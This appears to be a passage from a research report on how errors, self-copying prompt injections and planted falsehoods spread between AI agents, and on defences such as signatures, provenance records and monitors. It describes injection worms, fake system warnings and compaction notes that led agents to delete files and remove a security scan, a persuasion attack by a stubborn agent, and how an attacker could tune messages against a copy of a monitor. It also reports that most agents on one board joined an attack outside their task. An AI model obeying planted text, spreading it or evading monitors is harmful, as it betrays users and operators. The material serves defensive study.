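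Agents also began to doubt who had written a post. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and several verified the signatures they received. However, one agent considered verifying a signature, apparently did not, and acted on the message because it was signed.

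When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them took part, even though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent that did not take part had inferred that a peer was probably uploading malicious files. It accepted that the peer's attack was real, but declined to join because it judged the activity to be wrong.

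## How planted instructions and falsehoods spread between agents

Honest errors spread because agents repeat them as they work. An attacker can also plant instructions in an email or web page, worded so that the agent that reads them passes them on. Researchers have made such instructions copy themselves in laboratories, in simulations and in at least one commercial product. A planted falsehood can spread without an instruction. In a group discussion, a single agent can win over the others by repeating the falsehood and never giving way.

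### From a web page to a peer's message

Prompt injections work because models often obey text they were only meant to read. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) mentions a test of 11 popular AI agents in which ordinary project files contained hidden instructions to run a dangerous command. Ten of the agents were vulnerable to at least some of the attacks.

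Suppose the researcher agent in the financial-analysis chain also searches the web and finds a page where a stranger has hidden an instruction to leave a certain loan out of the company's debts. The researcher obeys and tells the analyst to exclude the loan from the ratios. The analyst normally works from the researcher's figures and requests, and nothing in the message shows that this request came from a web page. In Lupinacci and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, every model carried out a harmful request that reached it through a peer.

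The analyst can receive the instruction and obey it even if the researcher does not. An agent that quotes a suspicious page in its notes passes on any instructions in the quoted text. A framework that gives the next agent the whole previous conversation passes them on automatically.

### The reproduction number

The instruction about the loan affects only one report because it contains no request for agents to repeat it. Text spreads by itself only if, at every step, the hijacked agent copies it into something it writes, another agent reads that output, and the second agent obeys the text, including the request to copy it again.

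Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The same arithmetic applies to injections:

reproduction number = contacts per agent × chance of passing on × chance of acceptance

Contacts are the other agents that read something the hijacked agent writes. The chance of passing on is the probability that what a contact reads includes the planted text, and the chance of acceptance is the probability that the contact then obeys it. In this example, the agents are email assistants:

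| | Contacts | Chance of passing on | Chance of acceptance | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant model | 20 | 50% | 2.87% | 0.29 |
| Credulous model | 20 | 50% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Resistant model, more contacts | 100 | 50% | 2.87% | 1.4 |

The 2.87% comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which reports OpenAI's test of its own model. The other numbers are invented.

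An outbreak dies out if its reproduction number is below one. With the resistant model and 20 contacts, each planted injection hijacks about 1.4 agents in total, including the first. If the number is above one, the outbreak grows until it runs out of new agents to reach. At a reproduction number of 2, the tenth round of copying would hijack about 1,000 more agents. The third row shows that a resistant model is not enough to stop an outbreak if each agent writes to many others.

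An average acceptance rate can also understate the spread of a text that has already hijacked one agent, because the next agent may run on the same model and have the same weakness. At one extreme, 2.87% of attack texts would always work on that model and the rest never would. Each successful text would then have a reproduction number of 20 × 0.5 × 1 = 10. The true number is probably between this and the one calculated from the average rate, because the context around the text differs each time.

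Agents in a simple chain have one contact each, so the reproduction number cannot exceed one. The text can travel to the end of the chain but cannot multiply. If each hijacked agent passes the text on 90% of the time and the next agent obeys it 80% of the time, text that hijacks the first of four agents has about a 37% chance (0.72³) of hijacking the last. An orchestrator has more contacts, and a shared file or message board may have hundreds of readers.

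Acceptance of planted instructions can be very rare. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with standing instructions not to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. About 6,000 attempts failed. But nobody tried to make the assistant copy a message, and a request to quote an email looks far more innocent than a request for a password.

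### From a laboratory worm to OpenAI's simulations

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In 2024, Cohen and two colleagues in Israel built a worm made of text, which they named Morris II after a worm that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*, they tested it in a laboratory, on an email system they had written themselves.

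Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* reproduces a description of two methods researchers used to spread planted instructions between email assistants. In the first, the assistant searched a database of stored emails for material relevant to each request. The attacker's email sat in the database until a request brought it up. The model, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, then wrote an answer that included the planted text and private data from other emails. When the assistant sent this answer to a new person, that person's assistant stored it, and the process could repeat. In the second method, the researchers hid an instruction in an image that made the assistant forward the message to others.

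The first method adds a delay that the reproduction number does not measure. A planted email can sit for weeks before a model reads it, so when an operator sees no sign of spread, the next copy may just not have been made yet. Prompt Infection, another 2024 demonstration, dealt with injections that pass between agents in a multi-agent system.

OpenAI found a newer version of the problem in June and reported it on September 25, 2026. The attacks came from an automated attacker, which OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes as a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models so that OpenAI can fix them before wider deployment. As CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains, OpenAI gave attackers of this kind the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it.

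In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. Hidden text in the email set a rule about the language of replies and told the assistant to quote the whole message, giving a clerical-sounding reason. The assistant followed both instructions, so its reply carried the hidden text to the next reader. Email programs routinely quote earlier messages, so a person glancing at this reply would probably have noticed only the language.

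The other cases did more damage. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes three:

- A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.
- A fake "compaction note", the kind of summary that lets an agent continue after its context window has filled up, led an agent to remove a security scan from the script that builds a piece of software.
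- A chain of messages in the workplace chat service Slack led an agent away from its task step by step, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

The first two attacks posed as messages from the agent's own software. An agent has more reason to believe its own notes than a stranger's email, and less reason to check who wrote them. The Slack attack did not have to start with anything alarming, because each message only pointed the agent to another that seemed relevant.

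The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the Slack attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5. All the agents' tools were simulated. Cross points out that the examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. They show that a model can obey planted text and copy it, but not that the copy would work on the next agent to read it. The attacker was also trying to produce copying, so its success shows that copying is possible but is little evidence of how often such text would arise without that effort.

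### Products and real attacks

The clearest case of instructions copying themselves in a product is Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) explains how it works. An attacker hides instructions in a document that somebody later uses as source material for a new one. Copilot may treat the hidden instructions as part of the user's request, alter the new document, and copy the instructions into it. The new document can then pass them on to others in the same way, even if the original is no longer present.

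Here the text travels between agents in documents that people choose to reuse, not in direct messages. How often agents encounter it therefore depends on office habits, and they would encounter it far more often in a template that a whole department uses than in a private memo. Users' trust matters as much as the model's, since a colleague's report seems a safer source than a stranger's file.

In October 2026, the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin described a related danger in systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, alongside other protocols that carry messages between agents. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, reports that Mohiuddin showed how a malicious instruction can enter one component and pass to the next as an ordinary request. Because the request comes from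 a trusted internal sender, the receiver may check it less strictly than outside input. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" because the attacker enters through one protocol and then uses powers that only another provides.

Those powers can be considerable, because a server that gives agents access to tools may hold passwords and connect to a company's internal services. Antipov describes two software flaws alongside the disclosure. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, let a redirect send the server to internal addresses or any outside address. Google rated its severity 8 out of 10 and fixed it. The other, in a data-export tool from the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a database query and was rated 2.7.

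Both flaws are conventional programming errors, not cases of one agent believing another, and they matter more when an attacker can reach the server through a chain of agents. The disclosure supports the point that a chain can carry out an attack while every component does its normal job. It is weaker evidence about how readily agents accept such requests in practice. The instructions it describes travel along a chain but don't necessarily copy themselves.

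Planted text has also entered other products, with no sign of it spreading further. Cross mentions three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that could let an attacker use a doctored enquiry form to hijack agents and steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three by August 19. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, could expose data in a similar way.

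CBINEWS reports that OpenAI had no indication of a self-replicating injection in any actual security incident. This reflects what one company knew in September 2026, and an injection that spreads through quoted emails might be hard to recognise. The July attack on Hugging Face was real, but no outsider had planted an instruction to start it.

### An agent that never gives way

Unlike a planted instruction, a planted falsehood doesn't need to include a request to be copied, because agents pass on findings as part of their job. However, it must be persuasive if other agents already hold a different view.

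Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study an attacker who controls one agent in a group. The attacker cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions or change who talks to whom, and can only argue. To predict the result, they use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people revise their opinions in a group. In this model, an agent's view is the probability it gives to each possible answer, and the view changes after every round of discussion:

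new view = γ × starting view + (1 − γ) × [α × current view + (1 − α) × neighbours' average view]

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its starting view, and α is its reluctance to change its current one. Both lie between 0 and 1. The average gives more weight to neighbours that the agent attends to more.

Suppose three agents discuss the company's costs. A insists on the false figure of $71.2 billion, while B and C start out certain that the costs were $63.1 billion. B and C give equal weight to their own current view and to their neighbours' average (α = 0.5), and have no special attachment to where they started (γ = 0). After one round, B's own view still gives the false figure a probability of 0, and its neighbours' average is 50%, so B moves to 25%. C does the same. The table shows the probability that B and C give to the false figure under three assumptions:

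| Round | A compromises like the others | A never moves | A never moves; B and C have γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 31% | 44% | 32% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 39% |
| 5 | 33% | 76% | 46% |
| 10 | 33% | 94% | 50% |
| Eventually | 33% | 100% | 50% |

If A compromises, the group settles on the average of the three starting views. If A never moves, B and C close a quarter of the remaining distance to A in every round. They don't drift back, because each receives the other's current view, which has already shifted toward A. A can therefore win the others over just by holding its position, without a better argument or more attention than anyone else.

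Even a modest attachment to their starting views stops B and C halfway. The same attachment would hold back an agent that started out wrong and heard a correction. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, prompts that made models resist wrong peers similarly made them reject right ones. An agent that never changes its view can also help. If C had the company's filing and held to it, B would end up halfway between A and C, even with γ = 0.

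The equation has no term for intent, so an honest agent that has misread the filing and cannot be persuaded otherwise has the same influence as a liar. The attacker in the experiments was closer to a mistaken agent than to a liar, since Abedini and colleagues gave it a wrong answer as its own belief and told it to defend that answer against its peers.

### How well the model fits

Abedini and colleagues tested six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in groups of four, six or eight agents with one attacker. The agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a task. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged messages in ordinary language and reported a probability for every possible answer. The agents never saw the equation, which the researchers fitted to the reported probabilities afterwards.

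The equation fit the agents' views closely. Across the models and the two sets of questions, R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, where 1 means that the equation accounts for all the variation in the views and 0 means that it does no better than predicting their average. The fit was weakest for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model named. When the researchers fitted the equation only to the views up to round seven and predicted the last three rounds, R² was still 0.77 to 0.97.

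The predictions are better evidence than the overall fit, because an equation with several adjustable values can fit many curves after the fact. But the discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so there may have been little movement left to predict. A stricter test would compare the equation's predictions with the simple forecast that no agent changes its mind after round seven. The predictions also improved when the researchers updated the values after each round, which suggests that an agent's openness to its peers changes during a discussion, although the model treats it as fixed.

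### Where the attacker sits

According to the model, an attacker's position should also matter. In a star network, all the other agents talk only to a central agent, as subagents usually do with an orchestrator. Abedini and colleagues compared an attacker at the centre of a star, one at its edge, and one in a group where all agents talk to each other. They counted how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one by round ten, on questions that the honest agents all got right without an attacker.

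The table's middle column shows the equation's results for six agents, using the values from the example above (α = 0.5, γ = 0.2) and equal attention to all neighbours. The right-hand column shows the experimental average for groups of six.

| Attacker's position | Weight of the attacker's view in honest agents' final views | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 67% | 65% |
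| Group where all agents talk | 29% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 15% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so the similar percentages are partly luck. The real prediction is the order, which held across the models. The experimental percentages also depend on the researchers' prompts, which made some honest agents more willing than others to change their minds.

By contrast, most models in Ko and colleagues' experiment withstood a lone adversary among five peers. The deciding agent in that experiment read its peers' opinions only once before answering. In a ten-round discussion, an attacker has many more opportunities to persuade the others, and the honest agents start repeating its claim to one another.

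Abedini and colleagues recommend adding honest agents as protection against an attacker in any of the three positions, but their equations support this much less when the attacker is at the centre. In a group where all agents talk to one another, going from six agents to 21 would reduce the attacker's weight in the honest agents' final views from 29% to 9%. An attacker at the centre of a star would keep a weight of 67% however many agents joined. Its share of the whole group's average would fall slightly, but only because its own view would make up less of that average. The honest agents in a star hear only from the centre, so a hijacked orchestrator can mislead each new subagent as thoroughly as the first.

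## Which signals should make an agent suspicious

An agent has to doubt some messages to avoid accepting every error, but it will reject many sound ones if it doubts them all. Levine recommends selective suspicion, in which people become distrustful in the right situations and then think critically about what was said. To do this, an agent needs a signal that accompanies false messages more often than true ones. Each trigger for suspicion that Levine lists has a rough counterpart between agents, and software can also record how often each sender has been right.

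| Human trigger | Counterpart between agents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to deceive | A source that gains from being believed, or a request outside the sender's role | Honest errors |
| Dishonest-seeming behaviour | An unusual form, such as a command where data belongs | Falsehoods in the usual form |
| Contradiction within the message | Figures that do not add up | Errors that run consistently through a calculation |
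| Conflict with known facts | Conflict with a source or with the model's training | Anything the receiver does not know |
| A third party's warning | A flag from a monitor, a program or another agent | Errors that the third party also misses |
| (Not on Levine's list) | A poor record | A reliable sender's rare errors |

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 2% of messages are wrong, and a trigger flags 75% of the wrong messages and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it flags 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 15 of the 64 flagged messages, or about 23%, are wrong.

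The same calculation in odds makes it easier to add further signals:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of wrong messages flagged ÷ share of sound messages flagged)

Before any signal fires, the odds that a message is wrong are 1 to 49. A signal that fires on 75% of wrong messages and 5% of correct ones multiplies those odds by 15 (0.75 ÷ 0.05), raising them to 15 to 49. If a second, independent signal with the same two rates also fires, the odds rise to 225 to 49, or about an 82% chance that the message is wrong.

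An agent that acts only when both signals fire will catch about 11 of the 20 errors instead of 15, but raise two or three false alarms instead of 49. If it acts when either signal fires, it will catch about 19 errors and raise about 96 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms will be right.

The result also depends heavily on how often the sender is wrong:

| Sender's error rate | Alarms that are right, one signal | Alarms that are right, two independent signals |
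|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 53% |
| 2% | 23% | 82% |
| 10% | 63% | 96% |

Two signals are much less reliable together when they rely on the same evidence. If the second signal flags half of the sound messages that the first wrongly flagged, instead of 5%, only about 31% of the joint alarms are correct. Two models that read the same text and share misconceptions could easily have this many false alarms in common.

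Comparing a message with its original source is a better second signal because it adds new evidence. In the example, an agent that looked up only the 64 flagged messages would need about four lookups for each error it found. An agent that looked up every message would need 50, but it would also find the five errors that the trigger missed.

### Motive and role

Sanchez reports that people who know a sender's incentives can tell true messages from false ones almost every time. But agents in one pipeline usually work for the same operator, so motive rarely distinguishes their true messages from their false ones. Motive is more useful for judging text that comes from outside the system. A seller's page about its own product or an email requesting payment comes from someone who gains if the agent believes it, and a developer can label such sources in advance.

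A sender's motive is a better reason to examine a message than to reject it. In the experiment by Schemmel and colleagues, suggesting a motive reduced belief in the two poorer statements but not in the best one. An agent could likewise examine a seller's claims more closely and still accept those that independent sources support.

A related signal is a request that doesn't fit the sender's role. The researcher in the financial-analysis chain is supposed to send figures, so a request from it to change a supplier's bank details should raise suspicion. A program can detect this by comparing the type of request with a list of what each role normally asks for. This check would miss a false cost figure, since sending cost figures is the researcher's job. Neither signal catches honest errors, because the sender has no motive to deceive and stays within its role.

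### Conflict with known facts

Whether a claim looks plausible depends on what the reader knows. Levine gives the example of a study in which people detected lies with 36% accuracy. Any reader can see that this is poor, but only one who knows the research will find it hard to believe, because it is three standard deviations below the average result. He also advises people to reassess a claim's plausibility as they learn more.

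Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a defence called ARGUS that uses the extensive background knowledge language models gain in training. They tested it on MisinfoTask, their set of 108 tasks for teams of agents. Each task includes a false claim that contradicts something a well-trained model should know, and four to eight arguments for it. The researchers planted the claim and arguments in one agent's instructions, in a shared document database or in a tool's output.

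ARGUS adds a corrective agent that reads messages between other agents. It picks out doubtful sentences and compares them with information on the subject recalled from the model's training. If they conflict, it rewrites the message with a correction. It also guesses what the attacker wants the team to believe, and in the next round it concentrates on the channels whose messages most closely match that aim. In the main tests, though, it watched all but one of the channels, so the results give little evidence of how well it would work with only a few checks.

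The table shows the share of tasks that teams completed successfully, averaged over the three kinds of attack. "Self-check" is a simpler defence that tells each agent to reconsider whether its planned action might be harmful.

| Model | No defence | Self-check | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 82.6% | 84.3% |
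| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 69.5% | 72.4% |

ARGUS raised success by 3.6 to 11.0 percentage points, but teams that nobody attacked succeeded about 87% of the time. A model also scored how far each final answer supported the false claim, and ARGUS lowered this score by 17–34%, depending on the model behind the agents.

When the researchers gave the corrective agent the correct facts, the score fell only slightly further, for example from 3.50 to 3.32 out of 10 for attacks through an agent's instructions. Lack of knowledge was therefore not the main obstacle, unsurprisingly, since the false claims were about things that models already know. A model would not already know a cost figure in a new company filing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARGUS mainly addresses knowledge the model already has, and that external information that changes would probably need other defences.

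These results come from teams under attack, so they do not show how often ARGUS mistakenly corrects a true message. Li and colleagues mention that watching more channels may reduce task success by causing too many interventions. A false alarm could be especially harmful because the corrective agent tries to make its version persuasive.

### Contradictions within a message

A receiver that knows nothing about the subject can still check whether a message contradicts itself. Suppose the researcher reports revenue of $90.0 billion, costs of $71.2 billion and a gross profit of $26.9 billion. Gross profit should equal revenue minus costs, which is $18.8 billion, so at least one figure is wrong. A simple program can check this without a language model, and it will raise few false alarms apart from those caused by rounding or differences in definition.

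The check works only if the message includes related figures that the sender obtained separately. When the researcher misreads the costs, the figures won't add up if it copied the gross profit from the filing, but they will if it calculated the gross profit from the wrong costs. A developer can make this signal more useful by asking the researcher to copy several related figures from the source instead of deriving some from others.

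### Unusual form and a model's attention

Planted instructions often appear where the receiver expects data. If a handoff should contain only a company name, a year and a cost figure, a program can flag any extra sentence. This signal is almost useless in an orchestrator's message to a subagent, because those messages normally consist of instructions. It also misses a false number in the right place and commands that resemble routine text, such as the fake summary in OpenAI's simulations.

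He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, looked for subtler irregularities inside a model. When a language model processes text, components called attention heads determine how much weight it gives to each earlier word or piece of a word. He and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave more weight to untrustworthy messages than to sound ones, and that different heads responded to different faults. Their method, A-Trust, has three steps:

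1. A monitoring model reads the message along with the task and earlier messages.
2. The software averages the attention that each head gives to the message across the model's layers, producing one number per head.
3. Six small statistical classifiers use these numbers to estimate whether the message has each of six faults.

The researchers trained the classifiers on a collection of more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had exactly one kind of fault. The classifiers' results on this collection varied by fault:

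| Fault | Faulty messages caught | Messages without that fault flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 99% | 2% |
| Lack of clarity | 98% | 9% |
| Poor writing | 95% | 6% |
| Illogical content | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | 93% | 10% |
| Factual error | 91% | 33% |

Attention was much better at detecting off-topic messages than false ones. If 2% of messages had a factual error, only about 5% of the alarms for factual errors would be right. A-Trust therefore sends uncertain factual cases to another model that can search the web. This may help with public facts, but not with a figure from a company's private records.

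He and colleagues then tested the whole system on teams of agents under four kinds of attack. It caught 77–90% of the malicious messages and flagged 7–10% of the messages in ordinary tasks. Asking a model to rate the messages caught only 50–68%. If one message in 50 were malicious, about one in five of A-Trust's alarms would be right. The true share could be lower, because the researchers counted false alarms only on tasks that the team solved correctly, and messages in harder tasks may look more suspicious.

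He and colleagues conclude that attention can reveal problems that a model's own ratings miss. But their comparison is uneven, because they trained the attention classifiers on labelled examples and only prompted the rating model. For the collection of faulty messages, they also used different models for the two methods (Llama for attention and GPT-4o for ratings).

Filtering lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. The paper reports a loss of under two points, but the published error rates rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points, depending on the task and how the agents were connected. For one group answering physics questions, A-Trust lowered the error rate from 74.5% to 49.1% when an attacker was inserting errors, but raised it from 39.6% to 42.6% when there was no attacker. At those rates, A-Trust would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of tasks were under attack.

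The researchers think it's unrealistic for an attacker to adjust messages until they pass the monitor, because the monitor is inside the system. But they have posted their training data and code, and anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, so an attacker could build a similar monitor and test messages against it.

### Specific and general warnings

Gong and colleagues found that a warning from a third party is most useful when it identifies the error, so a monitor should write "the cost figure does not match the filing" rather than "this message may be unreliable". The receiver also needs to know that the warning is authentic, since one of the attacks in OpenAI's simulations was a fake system warning.

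A general warning makes people catch more lies but also reject more truths. The one-sentence warning tested by Becker and colleagues, however, helped models with little measurable downside. It concerned one piece of information that the agents could check, whereas the people had to decide whether to doubt a person based on little more than that person's manner.

The self-check in the ARGUS experiments also suggests that it matters what agents are warned about. It improved success by only one or two points, perhaps because agents were told to consider whether their actions were harmful, not whether their information was true. Agents also need something to check information against, which may explain the one case in which Becker and colleagues' warning did not clearly help a fully misinformed group. That group used Llama on factual questions that take several steps, where a model may not know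 enough to reject the passage. The other two models did benefit on those questions, so this evidence is weak.

A permanent warning also doesn't change the odds that any particular message is wrong, because it accompanies true and false messages equally often. It can help only by prompting the agent to make a check that does distinguish between them. If the agent has nothing to check against, the warning just makes it reject more true messages as well as more false ones, as happened with one of the monitors in Hu's experiment.

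Becker and colleagues tested their warning in separate debates, not over thousands of mostly sound messages, where even a small loss of accuracy on the true ones would matter more. People's suspicion tends to fade when nothing confirms it, but an agent that starts every task with the same instructions gets the warning again each time.

People who use the internet may already have become too sceptical. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, in which people more often rejected true information than accepted falsehoods. Constant warnings about misinformation could be one cause, though this finding alone cannot establish that. Developers can avoid this problem in agents by warning them only about sources that are often wrong, and by measuring how many true messages the agents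 then reject.

### A sender's record

Song and colleagues found that models came to trust peers that had agreed with them, whether or not those peers had been right. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tried to base trust on accuracy instead. They first gave small models two peers' answers to five earlier questions and to a new one. The models mostly ignored the history and judged the current answers, so their accuracy changed little when the researchers reversed the peers' reliability on the new question.

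Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) divides the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and summarises how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it receives this summary, the new question and the peers' answers. Zhou and colleagues also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In one version, they rewarded the model for naming the reliable peer in the first stage.

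This reward improved accuracy only in the two-stage version. On math questions where peers gave answers without reasoning, it raised a small model's accuracy from 75.7% to 81.1%. In a single-stage version, adding the same kind of reward lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers instead of the history.

The main tests had four peers. In the hardest setting, one was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The next table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions for the version of ECL without the extra reward. Only the Qwen model had special training. In the last column, the peer with the good record is wrong and a peer with a bad record is right.

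| Model | No peers | Peers, no history | ECL, trusted peer right | ECL, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points over answering alone when the trusted peer was right and lost 39 when the peer was wrong. On these figures, Gemini benefits from relying on the record only if the trusted peer is wrong less than about 22% of the time. GPT-5-mini gained less but was also harder to mislead, presumably because it relied more on its own judgement.

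Track records were unusually informative in these tests because a few questions are enough to distinguish a peer that is always right from three that are always wrong. Peers in a working pipeline may differ much less. If one is right 98% of the time and another 95%, both will answer five out of five questions correctly about 70% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues used ordinary models of different strengths as peers, the gains were smaller, and some models became less accurate.

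The history also contained no answer key, so the model could check its peers' earlier answers only on subjects it knew.

He and colleagues keep a different kind of record, a count of how many of an agent's messages A-Trust flags. If A-Trust flags more than 80% of them over the latest 20 queries, the system removes the agent. This caught every malicious agent in their tests and removed no honest ones. But the threshold is so high that it would catch only agents that misbehave almost constantly. If A-Trust flagged messages at the same rates as in one of the physics tests, it would flag only about 46% of the messages from an agent that was malicious half the time, so the system would probably keep that agent.

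### A plausible error from a reliable sender

The researcher's misreading of $71.2 billion would probably show none of these signals. The researcher has no reason to mislead anyone, and reporting costs is its job. The amount is plausible for a large manufacturer, as were many of the altered dollar amounts that models missed in Singh and Pawar's experiment. It is in the expected form, and the rest of the message may not contradict it. The researcher may also have been right hundreds of times before.

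A good record makes this error harder to catch, even if one signal fires. For a sender that is wrong 0.5% of the time, an alarm from the trigger in the earlier example is right only 7% of the time. A receiver that dismisses the alarm will usually be correct but occasionally let a serious error through. For the same reason, a receiver may dismiss alarms about an agent with a good record after an attacker has taken it over. Zhou and colleagues warn of this risk and say future systems need to handle sudden changes in reliability.

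They also tried giving the model its own independent answer before it considered its peers' answers. On 40 science questions where every peer was wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35% to 55% in the version of ECL that names the most trustworthy peer, still far below the 90% it achieved with no peers. The analyst in the financial chain could not do this, because it cannot work out a company's costs without the filing. To catch the error, some part of the system would have to compare the figure with the filing even though nothing about the message looked wrong.

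## Safeguards that do not depend on an agent becoming suspicious

Some safeguards work even if every agent keeps trusting its peers, because ordinary software enforces them from outside the model. Software can verify who sent a message, keep a claim's source attached to it, keep planted text away from the model that decides what to do, and refuse actions outside an agent's role. These measures stop many planted instructions, but sometimes agents complete far fewer tasks as a result. Most of the measures do not stop honest misreadings, although some make them easier to find.

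### Signed messages

To sign a message, the sender's software uses a secret key to produce a short code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered the text since. A signature does not prove that the message is true, because an agent that misreads a filing or obeys planted instructions signs the resulting message as usual.

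AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to sign messages between agents, verify the signatures before the receiving agent processes the messages, and reject any that fail. It recommends separate keys for each "trust zone", so that a key stolen in one zone does not work in another. It also advises adding these signatures to messages that cross boundaries under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for agents from different developers.

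The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents work together without access to each other's internals. Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A puts an agent's identity in the web request that carries a message, not in the message itself, and that the receiving server must authenticate every request. If the receiver forwards the message to a third agent, the proof of who wrote it is not included. Version 1.0 added signatures to "agent cards", which describe what an agent can do, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, notes that a signed card does not authenticate each request. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes six attacks on systems that use such protocols.

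*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) introduces a list of ten main risks for AI agents, which OWASP, a software security organisation, released in December 2025. One of the risks is insecure communication between agents, which Palo Alto Networks summarises as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", meaning a check on the content. Of these, only semantic validation could catch the wrong cost figure, and it would have to compare the figure with the filing.

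### Keeping the source and the figures with the claim

Cao and Dou tested whether a provenance record stops agents from changing claims as they pass them on. They passed claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through chains of five small models. Each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next one, without any new evidence. In one version, agents received only the previous agent's text. In the other, they received the claim together with its provenance record and returned both in a fixed format. The table shows how many claims kept their original meaning after the fifth agent.

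| Chain | Text only | With provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at all five steps | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

When agents in the mixed chain passed on only text, about a fifth of the final summaries contradicted the original claim. Adding the record almost eliminated these contradictions, but much of this effect may have come from its fixed format. The format gave the claim its own field, which could have prompted agents to copy the claim instead of rewriting it, and the study did not test the format without the provenance. The record also kept unsupported claims from growing along the chain but did not stop them from reaching the end.

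Agents do not reliably copy the record. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time. In Hu's experiment, two rounds of summarising removed an "unverified" note. It is safer for software to store the record and attach it to each message, so that no model has to reproduce it.

Even an intact provenance record may not change what the next agent believes. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the receivers gave up correct answers about as often even when the draft came from an "unverified tool". Provenance is therefore most useful to a program or person that acts on it, for example by blocking a payment if the account number has no source.

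A structured handoff replaces free text, which can lose details, with named fields. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes one agent recording that a user authorised the deletion of a database at a certain time. After a handoff, the next agent reads that the user has permission to delete databases. A date field would preserve the difference between that specific authorisation and a general permission. In the financial-analysis chain, the researcher could fill in the item, year, amount and page of the filing, and software could pass these fields unchanged to every later agent. The reviewer would then see $71.2 billion next to the phrase "significant cost headwinds".

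Fixed fields also leave less room for planted instructions, because a field that accepts only a number cannot hold a sentence. *APPA* (2026) describes a design in which an agent reads untrusted material in a temporary branch that can return only results in a fixed format.

### Separating instructions from data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data, and recommends adding protection outside the model.

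A design called CaMeL uses two models to protect a single agent without relying on it to become suspicious. A planner receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages, and the program treats that model's answers as values to store or pass on. An instruction hidden in an email can corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the program.

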